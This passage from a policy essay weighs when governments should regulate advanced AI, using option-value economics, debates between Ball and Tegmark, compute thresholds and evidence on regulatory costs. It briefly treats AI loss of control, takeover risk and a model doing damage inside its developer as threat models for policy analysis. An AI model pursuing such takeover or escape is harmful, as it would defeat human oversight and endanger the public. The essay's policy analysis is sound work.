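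Preparation can also shorten L. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log what they use their chips for, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Disclosing these figures doesn't slow any company down. But Larsen and Dean expect that if a government later decides to limit the share used to make AI more capable, it will be able to write the law faster because companies will already have built and tested the process. A measure like this may do more good by shortening a later rule's lead time than by preventing harm directly.

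Institutions and treaties that take years to build are easy to neglect when the news is about 2027. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports Ord's view that governments should hedge against early AI while building these slower protections, which may take many years. Ord's essay for Forethought works through the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an impact. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On his forecast, a treaty with the same lead time would keep the same share. On the November forecasts it would keep much less, though still some, and if transformative AI arrived in the late 2030s, there would be plenty of time to use the treaty.

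### Discounting

The calculations so far count a dollar of harm in 2031 the same as a dollar of cost today. Discounting at 3% a year changes little over such a short period. Harm in the middle of the 2029–2032 window would count for about 11% less, which would reduce the $175 billion to about $155 billion.

The discount rate matters more inside H, because most of what people stand to lose or gain from superintelligence lies further in the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can accept some chance of immediate extinction in exchange for much faster economic growth. With a 3% discount rate, growth of 30% a year and fairly strong risk aversion, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.0028%, about one in 36,000. With a lower discount rate, the planner accepts *more* risk, because extinction would come at once while the gains from growth would continue for generations.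 A planner with low risk aversion also accepts much more risk. So supporters of early rules who appeal to concern for the future also need a view on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich.

### Rules that change the date

The formula assumes that rules cannot affect the arrival date. This is reasonable for a reporting duty but wrong for a slowdown. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2028, it would then arrive in 2029. By then, a rule that takes two years to put in place would be in force if the government had started on it at the same time as the cap. A fast measure can therefore make a slow one more valuable, and Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to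 set up a more durable regime.

The forecasts are hard to use here because Lifland and colleagues did not settle on assuming no slowdown until August. Before that, they had not been clear about whether they were allowing for government intervention, and in practice had not thought much about it. The spring figures may therefore already include some chance of a slowdown. If so, AI could arrive sooner without a slowdown than those figures suggest.

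Postponing superintelligence does not necessarily reduce the danger. Gan separates the danger of operating the current model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far developers go, not how fast. Slowing down prolongs the danger from the current model and leaves the danger of advancing unchanged. The extra time helps only if people use it to learn how to make AI safer.

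Gan's calculation for the strong regime shows how much learning that takes. A cumulative hazard of x means a probability of 1 − e^(−x), so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the share of harm that a rule averts.) Gan assumes that each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, which reduces the later hazard to 0.493 after a twelve-month pause. The pause itself adds 0.018 because the existing AI model keeps running, and the total of 0.511 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. But Gan chose the 8.3% to produce that 40%, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work so well. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, the original danger would remain and the pause would add a little more.

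A slowdown also postpones whatever good superintelligence would do, including saving lives, as Bostrom hopes it would. For a rule that slows development, C could be as hard to estimate as H, and possibly as large.

### Harms that come first

Dangerous systems may exist before the forecast date. Gan's scenario covers 18 months of rapid progress, ending with AI that dominates top experts, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months before that point. A rule that takes effect on the day such AI arrives would be too late to prevent nearly all of that danger. Governments should subtract some months from every date in the forecast so that rules take effect before the danger begins.

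Weaker AI can also do harm regardless of when superintelligence arrives, for instance by helping someone break into a hospital's computers. A rule that averts some of this harm is useful from the day it takes effect, so the cost of a year's delay also includes the expected harm from weaker AI in that year, multiplied by the share the rule would avert. If that harm were $100 billion a year and the rule averted 5% of it, a year's delay would cost another $5 billion. For Kokotajlo this is a small addition to $44 billion, but for the sceptic it nearly doubles the total. This cost also applies if the only possible dates are 2027, 2037 and 2047, in which case a government that waited until 2034 would incur it for seven years.

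## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A government that postpones a rule may learn something useful in the meantime. V stood for this benefit in the test for delay, but its size was left unspecified. Economists have studied how large it is since the 1970s. Later knowledge helps only those who can still act on it, so an irreversible step gives up the chance to decide with better information, a loss that is easy to overlook. Option value is the value of keeping that choice open.

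### Irreversible harms and irreversible costs

The idea comes from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much it is worth wild. Suppose the best estimate slightly favours damming a valley. If the owners wait, they can learn more about the valley's worth and still build the dam later, but once they build, they can't get the valley back. The estimate therefore understates the value of preserving it, even for someone who cares only about average results. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

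Waiting has option value only when three conditions are all met. The OECD lists them as uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information.

McDonald and Siegel (1986) and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the argument for protecting the valley to companies, where it favours delaying investment. A company that builds a factory can't recover most of the money if demand collapses. As Tewari (2026) summarises the result in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the company should therefore generally want more than a positive expected profit before it commits.

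So irreversibility can support either side of a dispute about regulation. It favours an early rule if AI may do irreparable harm, and waiting if the rule requires spending that can't be recovered or becomes a law that nobody manages to repeal. "Waiting" can mean delaying the technology or delaying the rule, and the two are easy to confuse. Someone who wants to wait before building superintelligence is often asking for a rule now.

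Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied both effects in the case of climate change. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less now in case the damage is irreversible, but also to spend less on pollution controls in case the money is wasted. In a model of the climate and the economy, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases and a small one from sunk spending on controls, which slightly favours waiting. In a later model that included avoidable catastrophes, the build-up had the larger effect. The balance therefore depends on how bad the irreversible harm could be, which people also dispute in the case of AI.

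The same 1996 work suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one. Similarly, an AI rule that expires unless legislators renew it is easier to justify early than a permanent rule, because less of its cost is irreversible.

### A two-period example

Suppose a rule costs 10, all up front, and prevents a loss of 1,000 that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. The expected loss is 100, ten times the cost of the rule, so the rule passes an ordinary cost–benefit test.

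Now suppose the government can wait. It will then learn for certain whether the rule is needed, and will adopt it only if it is. But there is a probability r that superintelligence arrives first and the rule comes too late. In that case, the government faces the full expected loss of 100. Otherwise, it learns in time and pays 10 in the one case in ten where it needs the rule, which averages 1. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

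100r + (1 − r) = 1 + 99r

Acting now costs 10. If superintelligence can't arrive before we learn more, waiting costs 1, so even a rule expected to save ten times its cost is worth postponing. Waiting remains better as long as r, the chance that superintelligence arrives first, is below 1/11, or about 9%. If r is 20%, waiting costs 20.8, more than twice as much as acting.

More generally, let p be the chance of harm, C the cost of the rule and L the loss it prevents. If the rule is worth its cost to begin with, waiting is better when:

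r < (1 − p)C / p(L − C)

The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Change to the example | Waiting wins if r is below |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| Investigators miss 5% of real dangers | 4.3% |
| Investigators miss 10% of real dangers | Never wins |
| Investigators raise a false alarm half the time when there is no danger | 4.8% |
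| Repealing an unneeded rule recovers half its cost | 4.8% |
| Repealing an unneeded rule recovers all its cost | Never wins |
| People can repair half the harm afterwards | 18.4% |
| The chance of harm is 2% | 49.5% |
| The chance of harm is 50% | 1.0% |

Missed dangers matter far more than false alarms here, because a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm causes a loss of 10. If investigators miss 10% of real dangers, an all-clear still leaves a 1.1% chance of harm. That is an expected loss of about 11, which is more than the loss from a false alarm. The government would then adopt the rule whatever the investigators reported, so it has no reason to wait for the report.

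The rows about repeal matter for light rules. Most of the cost of a reporting duty is staff time, which ends when the duty does, so a government that adopts one too early loses little. A licensing system that drives companies abroad may have costs that continue after repeal. If the two rules are equally effective, the government should be willing to wait at a higher r for licensing than for reporting.

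The last two rows show that two people can agree about the date and reason correctly about option value, yet disagree about waiting because they differ on the chance of harm. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 2% should wait even if superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving first. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 50%, as Irving does for human extinction, should act unless r is below 1%.

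### Why more learning doesn't always mean more caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that someone who expects to learn more should take more care to keep options open in some cases but not in others. In his set-up, a person makes a choice, receives some information, and then makes another choice before the uncertainty is fully resolved. He asked how the first choice changes if the information will be better.

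If the first choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible, expecting better information always weakens the case for making it. The same is true in the example of a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. The better the information the planner expects, the less land they pave today.

Saving is different because expecting to learn more can lead people to save either more or less. Money spent today is gone, so a person who will soon learn more about investment returns has a reason to save more now and invest it when they know more. But they also expect to invest better later, so they can worry less about the future and spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. In Epstein's model, people save more if this number is below 1 and less if it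 is above 1, and economists often use values above 1.

*The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that the cautious result holds more widely than economists had recognised. But it too finds that the result fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

Expecting to know more later doesn't determine how strict AI rules should be today. A government that expects to have reliable warning of danger and a fast way to stop development could reasonably allow more risk until then, just as a driver with good brakes can go faster. But if a step is close to all-or-nothing, such as releasing an uncontrollable system, Epstein's simplest case applies, and the prospect of better information is a reason not to take that step yet.

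### Models of AI regulation with learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a model in which learning favours adopting a new technology slowly. An economy can move from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology grows faster but may prove disastrous, in which case some of the sectors using it could not switch back. Society learns only by watching whether a disaster occurs, and each year without one makes it more optimistic.

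A planner in this model should adopt the technology in a sector once the gain from using it now exceeds:

μ × λ × η × the loss from a disaster

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the old technology's output and any continuing damage, discounted to the present.

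In their main illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, set λ at 5% a year, and assume that half the sectors can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would fall to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

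In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. If damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

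The numbers don't apply well to superintelligence. A year without a disaster is reassuring only if the disaster could have happened that year, so we learn little from such years before superintelligence exists. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the technology can improve safely while nobody uses it. If a system could do damage inside the company that built it, limiting adoption would come too late.

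Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about how society learns and often reaches the opposite conclusion. They assume that evidence comes with time, however many people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI, and discover it sooner the more they use it.

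Suppose, for illustration, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage of 4 in each, with no discounting. Without learning, AI is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals any harm and people can then stop, AI is worth adopting at up to a 40% chance of harm. Between 25% and 40%, society accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether to continue in the second. At exactly 40%, the expected loss is 0.6, which the 60% chance of a benefit of 1 in the second period offsets.

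If people can't stop using AI once they adopt it, the best level of use in the first period falls from full use to two-thirds when the chance of harm is 20%. At a 28% chance of harm, nobody would adopt AI without the chance to learn from using it. With that chance, it is still worth starting at about 43% of full use, because the trial may show that wider use is safe.

Gans summarises how learning changes early adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything. An "optimistic" planner here is one who would adopt AI without learning:

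| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The disagreement is older than the debate about AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument for postponing development assumed "independent learning", in which information comes with time whether or not anyone develops the land. The argument is weaker if the only way to find out what a dam does to a valley is to build one.

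The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Gans considers harms such as misinformation, job losses and weaker cybersecurity, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern AGI. Effects on schools or elections may not show up until millions of people use a product. But a laboratory can test an unreleased model to see whether it will help someone make a weapon. Learning by doing is a very poor way to study loss of control over superintelligence if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, because there would be no second period in which people could use what they learned.

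Newer models include policies between a full release and a complete halt. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that can release its AI to a small group to find out whether it is harmful. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require this limited test and use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the AI. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example of such a test.

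Guerreiro and colleagues explain why a tax on harm could not replace mandatory testing. A developer who believes its AI is harmless expects to pay almost nothing, so it releases the AI anyway. If the regulator adjusted the tax to each developer's beliefs, developers would have an incentive to exaggerate their worries to get a lower tax. Mandatory testing avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. But Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the policy counts as best even if the developer was right. They also assume that the regulator can reverse a release. If it can't, testing has no value in their model, because nobody can use the results.

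In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn about a technology both by using it and by letting time pass. If expansion can't be reversed, expanding the technology teaches people about it but may lock in a dangerous one, while waiting delays its benefits. They propose that a regulator cap how far a company may expand the technology in each period, and adjust the cap as the regulator learns. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

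The reason is that the cap limits only companies that want to go faster. A company that chooses to go slower has probably learned something or wants to keep its options open, and either helps society too. The regulator also has no incentive to abandon such a cap later. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), similarly finds that regulators should change a limit on use only when their own beliefs change. But Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company facing a regulator that can enforce a hard limit. They leave out rival countries, and the regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger to set the cap.

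In these models people learn whether AI is dangerous, while Gan considers learning how to make it less dangerous when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In his scenario, researchers have to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, or halve it about 5.8 times, to get below a fixed monthly ceiling. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power devoted to safety, the work takes a little over 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months (18 at full speed plus a year of delay) before a rival could catch up. The company can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. In practice the research has to be more productive than that, because the company also needs some computing power to develop AI.

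Gan also considers when to do the research. Later research may be more productive because researchers can study more capable models. But it can't reduce the danger people have already faced, and a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

### The conditions under which waiting pays

Waiting to make a rule is worthwhile when new information comes before superintelligence arrives, could change the decision, and leaves time to act. If any of these conditions fails, a government gains nothing by delaying a rule that already passes an ordinary cost–benefit test.

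Information is more likely to come first if someone is collecting it. Tewari compares waiting with running a pilot, a small trial that teaches a company what it couldn't learn by watching, and finds that the pilot is better exactly when the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. A reporting duty can serve the same purpose for a government. In the two-period example, suppose investigators would miss 10% of real dangers without such a duty but only 1% with it, the duty costs 0.5, and r is 3%. Without the duty, the government should adopt the main rule now, at a cost of 10. With the duty, it makes sense to postpone the main rule, because the expected cost of waiting is about 5.4, including the duty.

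A government can check whether new information would change its decision by writing down beforehand what it would do after each possible result. If it would ask for another year of study whatever the result, it isn't using an option. Management researchers whom Tewari cites say that a company's later choice counts as a real option only if the company will have a credible right to make it, limited losses in the meantime and a meaningful decision to take. A government that might lack the votes or the legal power to act after a warning should lower its estimate of V.

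As in the test for delay, r should cover only the time waiting adds before the rule takes effect, because the time to act includes the rule's lead time. If the chance of arrival in that period is 3% a year, the government can wait up to about three years before r reaches the 9% threshold. At 10% a year, it can wait less than eleven months. If officials also need an extra year after the warning to draft a rule they could have drafted now, that year counts toward the wait.

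## What is the strongest case for waiting?

The best defenders of waiting appeal to option value, but they also argue that rules written before anyone has much experience with a technology are usually bad, and that bad rules are hard to get rid of. Hardly any of them want AI to stay unregulated forever. They mostly disagree with supporters of early rules about whether rules or experience should come first.

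### Standards that come from experience

In late 2025, the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate between two people who disagree about this. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a ban on superintelligence.

Ball thinks officials who write standards for a new technology first, with no experience to draw on, tend to produce unrealistic and burdensome ones. He says the United States usually regulates after the technology is in use. Companies build it, people use it, and the people it injures sue. Over the years, companies and engineers agree on standards that reflect what went wrong, and the government eventually writes them into law. AI companies already face lawsuits claiming that their chatbots caused physical harm, and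 Ball expects them to lose some.

Tegmark agreed that regulating after the harm had worked for cars, where seat belts and speed limits came after the deaths. But he argued that technology keeps getting more powerful, and that at some point a single mistake does too much harm. Nobody proposes to allow the open sale of hydrogen bombs and regulate them only after the first nuclear winter. Ball partly agreed. He said that lawsuits are no help if everyone is dead, and that a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt any AI company and leave most victims uncompensated. He called such extreme risks a classic case for public policy that goes beyond liability.

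Ball expected safety standards for general AI models to emerge over the next decade or longer. Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, and Ball answered, "Maybe. Yes." He accepted that possibility because he put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without regulation.

The rule in the two-period example costs 10 and prevents a loss of 1,000, so it is worth having only if the chance of the loss is above 1%. At 0.01%, the expected loss is 0.1, a hundredth of the rule's cost, so Ball should reject such a rule even if he knew exactly when superintelligence would arrive. Someone who puts the danger at 5% can't rely on his conclusion, because for them it would be a disaster if standards arrived after superintelligence.

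Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of the drug thalidomide wouldn't have released it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. Ball's point also doesn't cover the harm a dangerous model could do while the company is still testing it.

Ball's timetable looks harder to defend a year later, partly because of things he has reported himself. In a February 2026 essay quoted in *monday ai radar 12*, he wrote that America's leading AI companies had begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. Ball's *Biography* lists METR, whose November report shortened many forecasts, among the groups he advises. He wrote about self-improving AI again that month, in a post that Mowshowitz discusses alongside the new forecasts.

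Faster AI research need not worry Ball, though. In the debate he pointed out that people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that no such loop has ever run out of control. Tegmark answered that humans had always been part of these loops and set their pace. The automation Ball described in February removes people from more of the AI research loop, so these precedents are becoming a weaker guide to AI.

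Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. Ball's sequence works only if they come later. A government could still legislate in a hurry if danger appeared, but it would be writing standards without experience, which is what Ball wanted to avoid.

### Rules that fix the wrong target

Every rule has to specify what it covers, and Ball doubts that anyone can do this well for superintelligence. He imagined an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasons about law better than any human and speeds up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without endangering humanity, and worried that a ban on superintelligence would cover it. Events have partly supported him. A law written in 2025 that treated solving a Millennium Prize problem as a mark of superintelligence would have covered a model in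 2026 that has not taken control from humans.

Tegmark thinks the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could list the outcomes that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government or help for terrorists building biological weapons, and require companies to show that the risk is small enough. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said that before building a reactor, a company must calculate that it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years.

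Ball's answer, the best part of his case, is that regulators need something specific to check. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer to show, for example, that its turbine blades have a chemistry that meets a technical standard, not to prove that a plane will never crash. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent requirement would be for a general AI system, and Tegmark didn't say. A licensing agency that opened tomorrow would have to improvise. But the same ignorance is a poor reason to be confident that companies can build the system safely without an agency.

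Legislators have often avoided the problem of definition by setting thresholds for training computation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California used the same number in its 2025 law on frontier (most advanced) models, and the European Union chose 10^25. These thresholds are already becoming outdated. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three powerful internal models"), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released this year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

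On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's statement was really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that McCandlish was talking about *most* models, so Anthropic's largest may still be above the threshold. Anthropic now wants rules to start at 10^25, according to Wissner-Gross (2026) in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*.

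Other measures have similar gaps. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves with shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while using reinforcement learning to make its models more capable.

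A definition that bans useful models can do much more damage than a threshold that misses dangerous ones, which leaves the public roughly where it would have been without the rule, apart from some added paperwork. Compute thresholds mostly have the second, less harmful problem. It's also unclear that waiting would have helped, since California legislated two years after Biden's order and chose the same number. Making the number easy to change is more promising, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission adjust its threshold without new legislation.

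### Who would use the regulator

Ball would worry about that remedy too, because an agency that can easily change its rules can also easily widen them. In an earlier essay, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he argued that AI threatens many established companies and professions simply by being useful. He expects that if an agency has broad power over AI, those groups will use that power as a "cudgel" to stop changes that would benefit everyone else.

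Ball illustrated this with an imaginary GPT-7 that is safe and very useful but displaces some workers. If the Supreme Court voted on whether the model would take over the world, he expected all nine justices to say it wouldn't. But if a board with union representatives and other stakeholders had to decide whether the model was dangerous or might eliminate jobs, it could well block the model.

His other example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Its trials measure average results across large groups of patients. Researchers have since learned that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's, and treatments designed for a single patient don't fit these trials well. Reform is difficult because the people who run the trials have a stake in keeping them. Ball fears that AI licensing would similarly lock in the assumptions of the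 year it began. He also thinks licensing substantially increases the likelihood of the outcome he fears most, a state in which a small group controls AI, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges and everyone else has little power.

When Tegmark asked whether the FDA should close, Ball said it needs deep reform, but that he wasn't denying the need for something like it. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the government. Ball had admitted that a vote limited to that question wouldn't worry him much, though he would still oppose the law.

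So Ball objects to broad mandates, and he predicts that democratic politics would broaden a narrow one. Legislators can make that harder by writing a short list of dangers into the statute and giving the agency an expiry date. With such a list, the agency may be unable to respond to a danger nobody included. Ball's objection hardly applies to a duty to report serious incidents, because such a duty gives a threatened profession nothing to veto.

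### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), Narayanan said that the slowest step comes after people have learned to use a new product, when businesses, laws and social norms adapt to it. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

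If change is that slow, society has time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who may build powerful AI. They think restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure or theft does more damage. Resilience includes better cybersecurity and better preparation for pandemics. Ball similarly recommends requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders for pathogens, a check that works whichever AI model the customer used.

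Narayanan also doubts the idea of superintelligence. Computers became far better than humans at chess because humans were limited by how much they could calculate. He thinks most tasks are more like writing, where people are limited by what they know about the world and by how persuasive any text can be. To learn more, an AI would often have to run slow experiments, some on people.

Kokotajlo replied that an AI needs to be only slightly better than the best humans at everything that matters. When Narayanan asked why slightly better AI would speed things up so dramatically, Kokotajlo answered that there would be a great many copies, each thinking much faster than a person. His group had asked researchers how much less computing power would slow their work, then estimated what would happen if AI researchers worked at about 30 times human speed with the same total computing power. The group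 combined this with other methods to estimate a 25-fold speed-up of AI research. Kokotajlo called the calculation hasty, and his group hadn't done one for rocketry or plumbing, so Narayanan's point about experiments may still hold for most of the economy.

The two men agreed that 2027 would look much like 2025. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI advances rapidly inside the companies while the wider economy hardly changes. Slow adoption therefore can't settle the argument about safety rules, because an AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise.

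In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. That November, they and members of Kokotajlo's group published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agree that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile, and that governments should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of the slow-diffusion view, thus support several of the low-burden rules in the argument for acting, but they oppose restricting development without much better evidence.

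### Permissionless innovation

Ball accepts that extreme risks may justify rules before any harm occurs, while the policy analyst Adam Thierer starts from a stronger presumption against them. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless opponents make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm. He argued that society can deal with other problems if they arise.

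Thierer's main example is the internet. In the 1990s, American policymakers chose not to require permission for new online services and shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted. The United States went on to produce most of the world's largest internet companies. Thierer also points out that people can see the victims when a regulator allows a harmful product, but don't know what they have missed when it blocks a useful one. Planning around worst cases can therefore keep society from getting a technology's greatest benefits.

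This argument is strongest in the situation Gans calls learning by doing, if people can still correct the harm they discover. People had plenty of time to correct the internet's early mistakes, so the internet is a much less useful precedent for a technology whose first serious failure might be permanent.

Thierer's rule also has an exception for serious harm, and people who fear superintelligence believe it applies. Thierer and Tegmark would both let evidence override their defaults, but Thierer puts the burden of proof on regulators, while Tegmark puts it on companies. Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive doesn't settle who should bear that burden, though it makes the burden harder to meet for whoever does.

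### What early rules have cost

Defenders of waiting have good data on the costs of regulating a technology. Much of it comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. They estimated, using a model of the app market, that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successful apps. The study relies largely on comparing the market before and after the law, which can't fully separate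 the law's effect from everything else that changed in 2018. It also doesn't measure the value of the privacy that people gained.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman had a better comparison group. In a 2018 working paper, they compared technology venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law. Relative to American start-ups, European ones saw weekly deals fall by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fall by 39.6%. These effects were measured over a few months, so some investors may have been waiting to see how the law worked.

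The GDPR also seems to have helped some incumbents. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and analytics. One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to drop the small ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. A rule can therefore favour big companies even if they never capture the regulator.

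The app figures are weak evidence about the effects of rules for frontier AI. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student whose app earns a few hundred euros a year. A single legal bill gives that student a reason to quit. If a company spends $1 billion developing a model, spending another $10 million on reports and audits would raise its costs by 1%. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois target companies of roughly that kind.

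The investment result might apply more to a rule restricting which models companies may release than to one requiring incident reports. Thousands of start-ups build their products on those models, but investors in these start-ups have little reason to care whether OpenAI files an incident report.

Medical devices are a closer match for licensing. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than later entrants. She estimated that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. Almost every important frontier AI model is the first of its kind, so a licensing agency might impose this delay repeatedly. This supports Ball's warning about regulating before standards exist. But Stern also found that approval became much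 faster once the regulator published objective guidelines, and that the novelty of the technology made little difference. That is a reason to start work on standards early, even if licensing comes later or never.

Thresholds have drawbacks as well. Many French labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size innovate less, because growth would bring them under the rules, and estimated that this reduces innovation in France by more than 5%. AI developers could likewise stay just under a compute threshold. They would have little reason to do so to avoid a reporting duty, but a strong reason if crossing the threshold meant needing a licence that takes seven months to get.

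None of these studies measures the effects of a rule aimed at a few frontier developers. Together they make a good case against broad or slow rules, but a weak one against light duties for very large companies.

### Waiting as American policy

In 2024, Thierer proposed that Congress create a "learning period" for AI, during which governments would hold off on new rules. The House of Representatives passed a version of this in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that companies couldn't cope with fifty sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, objected that Congress was blocking state laws without replacing them. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

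A ten-year freeze that began in mid-2025 would have lasted until mid-2035. In his spring 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo gave AI a 63% chance of matching top experts before January 2033. Congress could have ended the freeze early or passed national rules at any time, so regulation would still have been possible. But state legislatures were the only ones in the US passing such rules, and a plan to wait for better evidence should let someone act when the evidence arrives.

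Temporary freezes also tend to last. In 1998, Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. In 2004, it stopped regulators from setting most passenger safety rules for commercial spaceflight so that the industry could gain experience. That restriction was supposed to end in 2012 and now runs until 2028.

After the Senate vote, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. In December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so a general freeze still required an act of Congress.

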